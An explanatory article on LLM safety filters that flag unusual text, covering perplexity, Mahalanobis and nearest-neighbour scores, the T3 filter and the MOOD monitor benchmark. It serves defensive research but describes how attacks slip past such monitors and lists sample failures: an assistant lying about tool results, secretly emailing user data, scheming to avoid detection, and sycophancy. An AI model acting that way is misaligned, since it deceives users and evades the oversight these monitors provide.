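# Safety filters that treat unusual text as unsafe

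## How a filter decides that a text is unusual

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually add a safety filter that checks what a user sends, or what the model writes back, and stops text that looks dangerous. Most of these filters are harm classifiers, also known as guard models. To build one, a developer labels many examples as safe or unsafe and trains a model to predict the label. A smaller group, called typicality filters, works without any notion of harm. The developer collects only acceptable text, measures how far each new text is from that collection, and flags any text that is far away, even if nobody has recognised any harm in it.

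A filter compares each text with a *reference set*, the collection of texts that defines what counts as ordinary. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses about 40,000 prompts from public collections of chatbot instructions. To make the comparison, a model turns the text into numbers. An embedding model maps each text to a list of numbers (its *embedding*, often about a thousand of them) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A language model can be used instead, and it gives a probability to each successive token, which is a word or a piece of one. The filter uses these numbers to compute a *distance score*, which rises as the text becomes less like the reference set, and flags any text whose score passes a *threshold*. The system can then block the flagged text, send it to a human reviewer, or just log it. The filter in *Trust The Typical*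 can also cut off an answer while a language model is still writing it.

These filters measure only how far a text is from the reference set. Using that distance to detect harm relies on the assumption that harmful text tends to be far from the set, and much of the argument about these filters concerns that assumption.

### Where the method comes from

Statisticians looked for unusual observations long before chatbots existed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) gives Hawkins's definition of an outlier, which most of the field accepts: an observation that differs so much from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. This definition concerns an observation's origin, not whether it is good or bad. The usual tools estimate density, meaning how closely the known data cluster around a point, and flag points where the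 density is low. Bishop applied this to the inputs of neural networks in 1994. Security engineers use the same reasoning to detect break-ins to computer networks. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) describes a recent version, in which a language model learns from normal log entries and the system treats any entry that the model predicts badly as an attack. The method assumes that logs of attacks differ from normal logs in vocabulary, syntax and sequence of events.

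Deep learning researchers came to the subject late. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) dates their field, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, from 2016. That year Amodei and colleagues called for systems that withstand changed conditions, and Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple baseline that treats an input as OOD when the classifier's confidence in its label is low. An OOD input comes from a different source or population than the reference data, whereas an outlier may be a rare draw from the same source. The first filters of this kind for language models appeared in 2023. Alon and Kamfonas proposed screening prompts by how badly a language model predicts them (cited in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, 2024), and Jain and colleagues examined the same idea that year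 among several baseline defences. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its safety training.

### Two filters that look for something else

A harm classifier needs examples of harm, which Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) generated for *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They took prompts from a public set of conversations, had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had another model judge how harmful each answer was. They then trained a language model on the resulting 85,164 labelled conversations to output the probability that a conversation is unsafe. They summarise the classifier's task as "is this safe?" and the task of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as "is this something I've seen before?"

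In one of their examples, the harm classifier and the OOD detector can give different answers about the same conversation. Every call to an outside tool in the training data succeeds and is labeled "safe". Later a call fails, and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The harm classifier passes the conversation because it has learned that tool calls are safe. An OOD detector can flag it because no call failed in training. The detector does not recognize the lie, and would have had the same reason to flag the conversation if the assistant had honestly reported the error.

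Another design measures how close a query is to known attacks rather than to ordinary text. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, embed 13,811 known attack prompts and score each new query by its highest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) to any of them. The filter blocks queries that score above a threshold. A new kind of attack therefore gets past this filter if it is unlike all the known ones, whereas it would have to resemble ordinary text to get past a typicality filter.

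The designs also respond differently to more data. When Alanova and colleagues used a quarter of their list of attacks, the filter caught 94.8 per cent of unsafe English prompts on one benchmark and wrongly flagged 63.2 per cent of safe ones. With the full list, it caught 98.1 per cent and wrongly flagged 80.1 per cent, because each added attack is another text that a harmless query can resemble. Adding texts to a reference set has the opposite effect. Each added text is another possible neighbour for a new prompt, so a filter that scores by distance to neighbours will flag the same number of prompts or fewer if its threshold stays fixed.

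### The scores

*Perplexity* is the score for filters built on a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(W)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(w_i\mid w_{<i})\Big),$$

where $\Pr(w_i\mid w_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity would be 100. The lower the number, the better the model predicted the text.

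A text's perplexity depends largely on its form. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports the perplexity of some very short sentences under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. "This film is good" scores 136.60, "This film is bad" scores 237.38, and "This film is goodd" scores 1,044.97. Here, the typing error raises the score far more than reversing the meaning does. Feng and colleagues looked at individual tokens and noticed that, because the score is an average, a few strange tokens in a long conversation barely raise it.

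A perplexity filter's reference set is the data its language model was trained on. Feng and colleagues make this set explicit by training their model further on safe conversations only. If a developer uses an off-the-shelf general-purpose model, the reference set is that model's training data, which the developer did not choose.

*Mahalanobis distance* works on embeddings. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the reference embeddings and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, a table of how much the set varies in each direction and how the directions vary together. Then

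$$D_M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

Ordinary (Euclidean) distance is the same formula without $\Sigma^{-1}$. With this matrix included, a step of a given length counts for more in directions where ordinary texts vary less.

Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance can rank the same two points differently. Suppose the reference embeddings are two-dimensional, with a mean of (0, 0), a standard deviation of 4 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, and no correlation between the axes. Point A lies at (6, 0) and point B at (0, 3). By Euclidean distance, A is farther from the mean, at 6 compared with 3 for B. By Mahalanobis distance, A scores 6/4 = 1.5 and B scores 3/1 = 3, so a filter with a Mahalanobis threshold of 2 would flag B and pass A.

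The score can mislead because it uses only the mean and covariance of the reference set. Suppose half of the reference texts lie on the line $x=-4$ and half on the line $x=4$, each half with a vertical standard deviation of 1 around zero. The mean is still (0, 0) and the standard deviations are still 4 and 1, so every Mahalanobis distance is unchanged, even though no reference text is now near the centre.

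*Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour* avoids this by dropping the summary. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every embedding to length one, measure the distance from the new embedding $z^*$ to each reference embedding, sort, and take the $k$-th smallest:

$$r_k(z^*)=\lVert z^*-z_{(k)}\rVert_2.$$

They worked on images, and part of their motive was that the Mahalanobis method assumes a Gaussian bell shape, but the embeddings of their image classes failed a statistical test of normality. The scores below leave out the scaling to length one, which would make no sense for a toy example in the plane. For the two-clump reference set, with plenty of texts and a small $k$, the scores are roughly as follows.

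| Point | Euclidean distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to near neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (6, 0) | 6 | 1.5 | about 2 |
| B (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | about 4 |
| The mean (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | about 4 |

In the last row, the point that is perfectly ordinary by both mean-based scores is as unusual as B by the neighbour-based score.

### The typical set

When data have many dimensions, the region around their centre is empty even if they form a single round cloud rather than several clumps.

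A coin makes the point without any geometry. Take one that lands heads nine times in ten and toss it 1,000 times. The single most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, and nobody will ever see it, since its probability is about 2 in $10^{46}$. What turns up is a sequence with roughly 900 heads. Each such sequence is less probable than the all-heads one, but there are so many of them that together they hold nearly all the probability. They make up the *typical set*. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use the standard definition: a run of $N$ independent samples from a distribution $p$ is typical if

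$$H[p]-\epsilon\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}-\log p(x_n)\;\le\;H[p]+\epsilon,$$

where $H[p]$ is the entropy, the average surprise of a sample from $p$, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. The bound has two sides. A sample can fail by being too surprising, and it can also fail by not being surprising enough.

For a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each, the definition gives a shell of radius $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ around the mean. With 1,024 dimensions and $\sigma=1$, the radius is 32. Distances from the mean vary around that value by only about 0.7, so nine samples in ten lie between roughly 30.8 and 33.2. In two dimensions the average distance is 1.25 and the variation is about half of that, so a drawing on paper doesn't show a shell. The density is highest at the mean, but few samples fall near it because the region there has so little volume. Halving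 the radius of a ball in 1,024 dimensions divides its volume by $2^{1024}$.

Ganguly and colleagues report such a shell in real text. They embedded 10,000 safe texts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, in 1,024 dimensions and measured each text's distance from the mean. The distances closely match the distribution that theory predicts for a Gaussian ($R^2$ above 0.99 on a quantile-quantile plot), and 90 per cent of the texts lie within a shell around the mean.

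In any dataset, 90 per cent of the points lie within some ring around the mean, so this result is informative only about how thin the ring is and how well the curve fits. The theoretical curve centres on 32, but the embeddings that Ganguly and colleagues feed to their filter have length one, so the fit assumes some rescaling. Harmful texts could lie at the same distance from the mean as safe ones, in another direction, so the shell of safe texts alone does not show where the harmful ones are.

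A text near the centroid is not necessarily typical, and a filter with a one-sided threshold tests only for nearness to the centroid. Nalisnick and colleagues ran into this problem with an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave *higher* probability density to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images. Bishop's rule, which flags low density, would have accepted the house numbers. To fix this, Nalisnick and colleagues flag a batch of inputs when its average surprise differs from the entropy by more than $\epsilon$ in either direction. They estimate the entropy from the training data and set $\epsilon$ by measuring how far many random batches of held-out ordinary data differ from that estimate.

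The test works much better on batches than on single inputs. With one model of clothing images, it flagged 14 per cent of batches of two handwritten digits and 100 per cent of batches of ten. But another model of the same clothing images assigned pictures of letters almost the same spread of densities as clothing, and the test flagged only 1 per cent of those batches even when each contained 25 images. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, in *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning*, explain that the test is weaker on single inputs because ordinary samples vary a good deal. A large deviation in one sample may therefore mean nothing, while over a group the variation averages out. Their own method groups each input with its nearest neighbours.

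A safety filter usually has to judge one prompt at a time, which is the hard case. Filters also commonly skip the two-sided test. The perplexity and Mahalanobis detectors of Feng and colleagues, for example, treat only high scores as anomalous. Such a filter can pass a page that repeats one word, even though hardly anyone sends such a page, because a language model predicts the text very well. Many systems called "typicality filters" therefore never test whether a text belongs to the typical set in the strict sense.

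### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR@95

A score is not yet a decision. As Diers and Pigorsch stress, a working system has to say yes or no, so someone must pick the threshold. With a typicality filter this takes no harmful examples at all. Feng and colleagues choose the threshold $t_\alpha$ so that

$$\Pr_{x\,\sim\,\text{safe}}\big(S(x)>t_\alpha\big)=\alpha,$$

where $S$ is the score and $x$ is a safe conversation from the same source as the training data, and they set $\alpha$ at 1 per cent. The recipe for nearest neighbours in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) comes to the same thing: compute the score for each of the $n$ reference texts, sort, and take the one in position $n(1-\alpha)$. With 10,000 texts and $\alpha$ at 1 per cent, that is the 9,900th.

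Lowering the threshold produces more *false alarms*, harmless texts that the filter flags. Raising it produces more *misses*, harmful texts that it lets through. A threshold can eliminate both only if the scores of harmless and harmful texts do not overlap. When harmless texts far outnumber harmful ones, most flags can be false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million harmless prompts and a thousand harmful ones a day, and the filter catches half of the harmful ones at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It then raises 10,500 flags, of which 500 are correct. A reviewer can tolerate these false alarms more easily than a user whose prompt the system silently blocks.

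The 1 per cent figure holds for harmless text that resembles the reference set, because the developer measured it on such text. The procedure does not guarantee the same rate for other harmless text.

To compare filters without choosing a threshold, researchers report the *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random safe one. If two harmful texts score 5 and 2 and two safe ones score 3 and 1, the harmful text scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect filter gives 1, and a value under 0.5 means that the harmful texts tend to look more ordinary than the safe ones. In a comparison of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly and colleagues measured 0.733 for Euclidean distance and 0.944 for Mahalanobis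 distance, so the rescaling in the toy example can make a real difference.

A filter can have a respectable AUROC and still be of little use, because AUROC averages over thresholds, including ones that no operator would choose. On one English benchmark, the attack list of Alanova and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.829 but caught only 25.6 per cent of the attacks when false alarms were held to 1 per cent.

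*FPR@95* is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95 per cent. Papers disagree about which class is "positive". Ganguly and colleagues count harmful text as positive, so their figure is a false alarm rate, the share of safe prompts that the filter flags when it catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones. Sun and colleagues count in-distribution data as positive, so their figure is a miss rate, the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector accepts when it also accepts 95 per cent of the in-distribution ones.

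The two conventions can give very different FPR@95 values for the same filter. In one hypothetical case, the scores of safe texts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful texts follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is 0.91 whichever class is positive. A threshold of about −0.3 catches 95 per cent of the harmful texts but also flags 61 per cent of the safe ones, so the FPR@95 is 61 per cent under the convention of Ganguly and colleagues. A threshold of about 1.6 accepts 95 per cent of the safe texts but also lets through 25 per cent of the harmful ones, so the FPR@95 is 25 per cent under the convention of Sun and colleagues.

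## The case for modelling safe text and flagging the rest

A harm classifier learns the kinds of harm its developer anticipated, so attackers look for others. An attacker needs only one new kind of prompt, while the developer has to keep adding examples to cover whatever attackers might try next. Ganguly and colleagues describe this as a cat-and-mouse game that favours the attacker, and they propose modelling acceptable use instead. On their conference slides, they describe the filter's task as answering the question "Does this still look like typical safe usage?" Developers can collect a sample of harmless prompts because people send them constantly, and a filter that learns only from this sample needs no list of threats.

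Evidence supports the complaint about harm classifiers. Young (2025) tested ten of them in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. All ten were less accurate on newly written prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks, and the accuracy of the one with the best overall score fell from 91.0 to 33.8 per cent. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' expectation that safety training will always leave some inputs unanticipated.

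### An old rule from computer security

People who protect files and networks already knew this argument. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, fail-safe defaults, which they credited to E. Glaser, is that a system should refuse access unless some rule permits it. They pointed out that security is a negative requirement, that nobody may get in without authority. To prove that a system meets it, a designer would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. When a system refuses access by default, a forgotten permission keeps out a legitimate user and the error soon comes to light, whereas in a system that allows access by default, a forgotten prohibition lets in an intruder, and in normal use perhaps nobody notices.

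Thirty years later, the firewall designer Marcus Ranum illustrated the point with numbers in an essay, *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. A typical antivirus package knew about 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer. He thought it absurd to keep a list of viruses, which grew by hundreds of entries a month, when a list of his legitimate programs would do. One of his examples comes close to a typicality filter. In 1994 he needed software to alert administrators to trouble in a system's logs. His first version searched for entries known to be bad. His second discarded every entry known to be uninteresting and reported the rest, which included errors he would never have thought to look for.

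The analogy with language models is limited. Ranum could list his 30 programs and check whether a program was on the list, but nobody can list every acceptable prompt, because most future harmless prompts will be ones nobody has written before. A filter therefore has to judge prompts by how close they are to a sample of safe ones, and an attack that happens to be close gets through. The argument that mistakes are visible is also weaker here, because a customer whose prompt is blocked may leave without reporting it, whereas an employee locked out of a file phones the administrator.

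Besides the security rule, the argument depends on acceptable prompts occupying a fairly compact region of embedding space and harmful prompts falling outside it. Ganguly and colleagues cite the thin shell of Alpaca texts as evidence of the compactness. They reason that harmful prompts fall outside because an attack has to depart from natural language to exploit a weakness in the model. This is plausible for attacks that append gibberish to a prompt, but much less obviously true of a plainly worded request for something dangerous, which doesn't exploit any weakness.

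### How T3 scores a text

The filter in *Trust The Typical* (T3) adapts an image method from *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024). Earlier detectors estimated the probability of an image from its pixels. Ganguly and colleagues suspected that these detectors failed because two pictures can have similar pixels but quite different content. They switched to embeddings, which keep more of the content and discard much of the texture and background.

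T3 first embeds each text with three models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2, and scales every embedding to length one. It uses several models because a text whose embedding is ordinary in one model may stand out in another.

Next, T3 measures the text's neighbourhood. Let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be the embeddings of the reference texts and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ those of the texts under test. Let $B(x_i)$ be the smallest ball centred on $x_i$ that contains its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other reference texts. Define $B(y_j)$ in the same way, with neighbours taken from the other texts under test. T3 computes four measures from these balls, where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

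- *Precision* is 1 if the text lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise: $P_j=\mathbb{1}\big(y_j\in\bigcup_i B(x_i)\big)$.
- *Recall* is the share of reference texts that lie inside the text's own ball: $R_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big(x_i\in B(y_j)\big)$.
- *Density* is the number of reference balls that contain the text, divided by $km$: $D_j=\frac{1}{km}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big(y_j\in B(x_i)\big)$.
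- *Coverage* is 1 if the text's own ball contains at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise: $C_j=\mathbb{1}\big(\exists i: x_i\in B(y_j)\big)$.

Precision is 1 if density is above zero and 0 otherwise, and coverage depends on recall in the same way. The four numbers therefore measure two things, each with a graded score and a yes-or-no score.

As a toy example, suppose embeddings are single numbers, the reference texts are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and $k$ is 1. Each reference text's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, so every reference ball has a radius of 1. The test batch has three texts, at 1.4, 2.2 and 9.

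| Text | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 9, after a text at 9.5 joins the batch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The text at 9 is clearly an outlier, but its coverage in the original batch is 1. Its nearest neighbour in the batch is the text at 2.2, so its ball has a radius of 6.8 and contains the reference text at 3. Adding a text at 9.5 to the batch shrinks the radius to 0.5, and the ball then contains no reference text.

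By these definitions, a text's recall and coverage depend on the other texts that arrive with it. A harmful prompt looks more unusual among many similar prompts than it does alone among harmless ones. Recall and coverage also contribute much of T3's performance. Ganguly and colleagues ran T3 on four test sets with different combinations of its measures. Precision and density alone gave an AUROC between 0.949 and 0.967, recall and coverage alone gave 0.985 to 0.999, and all four together gave at least 0.997. Some of the gain from recall and coverage may not carry over to a working service, because live traffic mostly doesn't contain harmful texts in bulk as a benchmark does.

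They also tried replacing the balls with ellipsoids fitted to the local spread of the data, a neighbourhood version of the Mahalanobis distance. In so many dimensions the ellipsoids became extremely elongated, and the filter did little better than guessing.

T3 represents each text as a list $T$ of twelve numbers, made up of four measures from each of three encoders. To learn which lists are normal, it randomly splits the reference set into two halves and treats one half as reference texts and the other as texts under test. This produces many example lists for texts known to be acceptable. T3 then fits one of two standard models to those examples, without using any harmful text.

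A Gaussian mixture model describes the examples as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, up to 64 of them in T3, with the number chosen by a criterion that penalises needless clouds. If cloud $c$ has weight $\pi_c$, mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, the distance score of a text is

$$S(y)=-\log\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}\big(T(y);\mu_c,\Sigma_c\big),$$

which is large when the twelve numbers are improbable for safe text. The alternative is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the examples and scores a text by its position relative to that boundary. T3 finally squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1.

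Because the model learns the usual values of the measures, it can score a text as unusual for having too many reference texts nearby as well as too few. This makes T3 closer to the strict idea of a typical set than filters that test only for large distances. T3 doesn't supply a threshold, so an operator has to set one on held-out safe texts in the usual way.

### What the theorems establish

Ganguly and colleagues work out what the four measures should be, on average, when the texts under test come from the same distribution as the reference set:

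$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{k}{n},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{1}{m},\qquad \mathbb{E}[C]\le 1-\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)^m,\qquad \lim_{m\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[P]=1.$$

The result for recall follows from symmetry alone. If all the texts come from one distribution, a reference text is as likely as each of the other $n-1$ texts under test to be the nearest to a given text under test, or the second nearest, and so on. The reference text is one of $n$ equally likely candidates for $k$ places, so it falls inside the ball with probability $k/n$. Swapping the roles of the two collections gives the result for density.

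With $k=5$ and 1,000 texts on each side, recall should average 0.005 and density 0.001. Average coverage is about 0.969, slightly below the upper bound of 0.993. Coverage is 0 only when the five texts nearest to the one under test, across both collections, all come from the test side. With equal numbers on each side, this happens about once in 32 times.

The theorems then describe three ways in which harmful text could differ from the reference distribution and the measures would reveal it.

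If a share $\alpha$ of the harmful texts lies in regions where safe text never occurs, average precision falls toward $1-\alpha$ as the reference set grows. With $\alpha=0.3$, it approaches 0.7.

Harmful and safe text may instead occupy the same regions in different proportions. Let $r(y)$ be the density of safe text at a point divided by the density of harmful text there, and let $\lambda$ be the ratio $m/n$. Ganguly and colleagues give the limit of average coverage as

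$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda k\,r(y)}\big],$$

which is highest when $r$ is 1 everywhere, meaning that the two distributions are identical. The derivation treats the share of harmful text inside each ball as almost exactly $k/n$. For a fixed $k$ that isn't right, since the share varies a good deal from ball to ball, and allowing for the variation turns the expression into $1-\mathbb{E}[(1+\lambda r(y))^{-k}]$. The conclusion survives the correction, because this version also peaks when the distributions match. Take $k=5$ and equal numbers of texts, and suppose that $r$ is 0.2 for half of the harmful texts and 1.8 for the other half. Average coverage then falls from 0.969 to about 0.80.

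Finally, the distributions may differ in only one small region, for instance because many attackers use the same template. Coverage also falls in this case, but only slightly if the region holds few of the harmful texts.

The theorems concern differences between distributions, not harm, so the proofs would still hold if the harmful texts were replaced with questions about Portuguese cookery. Ganguly and colleagues show that the two sources can be distinguished by averaging over enough texts, which is a weaker result than being able to judge a single prompt. The calculation also assumes that every text under test comes from the harmful source. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful and the rest match the reference set, average precision moves by at most 0.001. The theorems guarantee that these measures respond to harmful text if its distribution differs from that of the reference set, but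 only experiments can establish whether it does.

### Results on harmful text

Ganguly and colleagues compared T3 with harm classifiers, commercial moderation services and other distance-based detectors. The table gives AUROC for six collections of toxic comments and hate speech, and for prompts that violate policies on code and on human resources (HR). The last column shows the best result among the other methods on each test.

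| Test set | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.925 | 0.968 | 0.971 |
| Davidson | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.979 |
| HASOC | 0.920 | 0.963 | 0.948 |
| HatEval | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.938 |
| OffensEval | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.921 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.928 | 0.968 | 0.937 |
| Code violations | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.892 |
| HR violations | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.830 |

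These results are remarkable for a filter trained without labelled examples of abuse. Perspective API, a commercial service built to score toxicity, was the best rival in all six toxicity tests, and T3 with the one-class SVM beat it in five.

The choice of measures evidently matters, since simpler distance scores did far worse on the same toxicity sets. Distance to near neighbours reached 0.77 to 0.84, while Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.62 to 0.73, below its earlier 0.944.

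The results for code and HR best support the claim that one model of ordinary use can serve many purposes, because T3 used the same general reference set for both, without training on either subject. Its AUROC was also above 0.98 on prompts about education and cybersecurity, and about 0.96 on social media. But the safe texts in these comparisons came from general instruction collections, not from harmless requests about the same subject, so the scores may partly reflect a difference in topic. T3's AUROC was much lower on several collections of jailbreaks and directly harmful requests.

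To test T3 on other languages, Ganguly and colleagues used 30,000 safe prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and describe the resulting filter as trained only on English. They tested it on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 14 languages that include Hindi, Korean, Polish and Turkish. T3 with the one-class SVM had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language. DuoGuard, a harm classifier, scored higher in several languages, including French (0.993), but only 0.825 in Russian. On XSafety, a second multilingual set, which adds Arabic, T3 with the Gaussian mixture scored between 0.947 and 0.960. A company with users in many countries would want such consistent results. However, these tests measure how well T3 picks out harmful text in each language, not how often it flags harmless text in that language.

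### How much data and computing it needs

A new service seldom has 40,000 vetted prompts, but T3 can start with far fewer. Ganguly and colleagues varied the size of the reference set and found that the one-class SVM version had a high AUROC on most benchmarks with 500 safe examples, and an AUROC of about 0.90 with 1,000. A small team could read that many prompts in a few days.

To test T3 on answers that a language model is still writing, Ganguly and colleagues built the filter into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and had it score each answer about every 20 tokens. When an answer's score crosses the threshold, the program marks the answer as aborted and sends the user no more of it. Most of the filter's work runs while the model generates further tokens, using time when the graphics processor would otherwise be idle.

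The filter lengthened generation from 6.34 to 6.44 seconds (1.5 per cent) on 500 prompts, and from 38.01 to 40.29 seconds (6.0 per cent) on 5,000 prompts. The second increase is reported in the abstract as "less than 6%". The test used OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, whereas the first of T3's encoders alone has about 600 million. The team chose a small, fast model to make the test demanding for the filter. A larger model takes longer to generate each token, so the same checks should take up a smaller share of the total time, unless the larger model also leaves less idle time in which to run them. The reference set was also small, at 1,000 texts, and the work of comparing a new text with the set grows in proportion to the set's size.

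T3 took roughly 150 milliseconds to check a batch of 64 finished answers. Among harm classifiers, DuoGuard took 108 milliseconds, PolyGuard took 374 and MD-Judge took 1,524. Running time is therefore no great obstacle to using a typicality filter, even alongside a harm classifier.

### When the reference set is badly chosen

T3 learns from whatever text the developer supplies as acceptable, and Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that it works only if the developer chooses well. They tested it on pairs of chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset, using the responses people preferred as the reference set and the rejected ones as the harmful texts. Its AUROC was about 0.5, equivalent to guessing, and the other methods did no better. Many of the preferred responses contained profanity and other toxic material, so T3 could not treat such material as unusual. The two responses in a pair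 also often differed by only a few words.

They contrast this failure with a success against HILL, an attack that rewords a harmful demand as a student's innocent question. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 using 1,250 ordinary instructions as its reference set. The result is encouraging because HILL disguises harm as the sort of text that a typicality filter lets through, but the test used only 46 attack prompts.

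A well-chosen reference set can also prevent false alarms. OR-Bench is a collection of harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse because they sound dangerous. Ganguly and colleagues put 3,500 of these prompts into the reference set and then tested how well T3 could separate other prompts of the same kind from toxic ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.934, about the same as DuoGuard's 0.931. A developer who knows which harmless requests are wrongly flagged can add them to the set without writing a rule about what makes them harmless.

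Ganguly and colleagues defend their approach by saying that every safety method depends on its training data, and that harm classifiers also fail on unfamiliar input. Young's tests suggest they are right. But a harm classifier may pass or block an unfamiliar harmless prompt, depending on what it resembles, whereas a typicality filter flags it because it is unfamiliar. Ganguly and colleagues propose using T3 to screen out clear outliers quickly, and a slower method that reasons about context and intent to judge texts near the boundary.

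*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) presents another detector trained only on safe behaviour, but goes further and explicitly rejects using such detectors on their own. It, too, presents them as a possible way to catch attacks nobody has labelled yet. But it warns that when harmless users start to write in ways the reference set doesn't cover, false alarms increase, and the operator may loosen the threshold to reduce them. The filter then misses more dangerous texts too. Without some correction for such shifts, the service could end up less safe than with a well-calibrated harm classifier on a stable stream of prompts.

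## The case for adding distance to a harm classifier

A developer can use a distance score alongside a harm classifier. The score rises on unfamiliar conversations, which the classifier is most likely to misjudge. Feng, Srivastava, Dragan and Laidlaw therefore propose that a monitor flag a conversation if it looks either unsafe or unfamiliar. To find out whether adding distance helps, they built MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that tests monitors on failures their developer did not foresee.

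### Failures left out of the training data

Commercial harm classifiers have trained on so many safety examples that researchers can hardly find a failure that is new to them, and once someone publishes one, it soon enters the next model's training data. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of conversations. They then tested the monitors on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of it:

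- *jailbreaks*, such as a question about sabotaging an aircraft's navigation system, written in a simple cipher;
- *false reports about tools*, where the assistant claims success after an error or uses a tool that doesn't exist;
- *hidden tool calls*, as when a user asks whether 17 is prime and the assistant also emails the user's data to someone without mentioning it;
- *insecure code*;
- *scheming*, where the assistant's written reasoning plans to harm the user and avoid detection;
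- *extreme sycophancy*, such as warm praise for a user who reports 13 murders;
- *controlling replies*, which steer the user towards self-defeating behaviour.

Each set has between 583 and 2,203 conversations. To check that the failures were new, Feng and colleagues had a language model search the classifier's training data for each one. For six of the failures, it flagged matches in under 3 per cent of the conversations it checked. For controlling replies, it flagged 7.8 per cent. They attribute most of the matches to the language model's mistakes. If some were real, controlling replies were less new to the classifier than the other failures, which would help explain why it did best on them.

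Each monitor is allowed to flag 1 per cent of the 2,160 familiar safe conversations in the test set, so its threshold depends on the 22 or so highest scores among them.

### The weighted sum

Feng and colleagues combine the two scores by adding them:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is necessary because the scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the classifier's raw outputs are much smaller. Feng and colleagues tune $\lambda$ only on familiar data, because tuning it on the seven new failures would defeat the purpose of the test. They choose the largest $\lambda$ that does not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught at the 1 per cent threshold.

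Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the threshold is 0. An ordinary safe conversation with a classifier score of −4 and a distance of 60 has a total of −1 and passes. A strange but safe conversation with the same classifier score and a distance of 95 has a total of 0.75, so the monitor flags it. If the strange conversation's classifier score were −8, indicating high confidence that it is safe, its total would be −3.25 and it would pass. The sum is therefore less strict than a rule that flags every conversation that fails either check.

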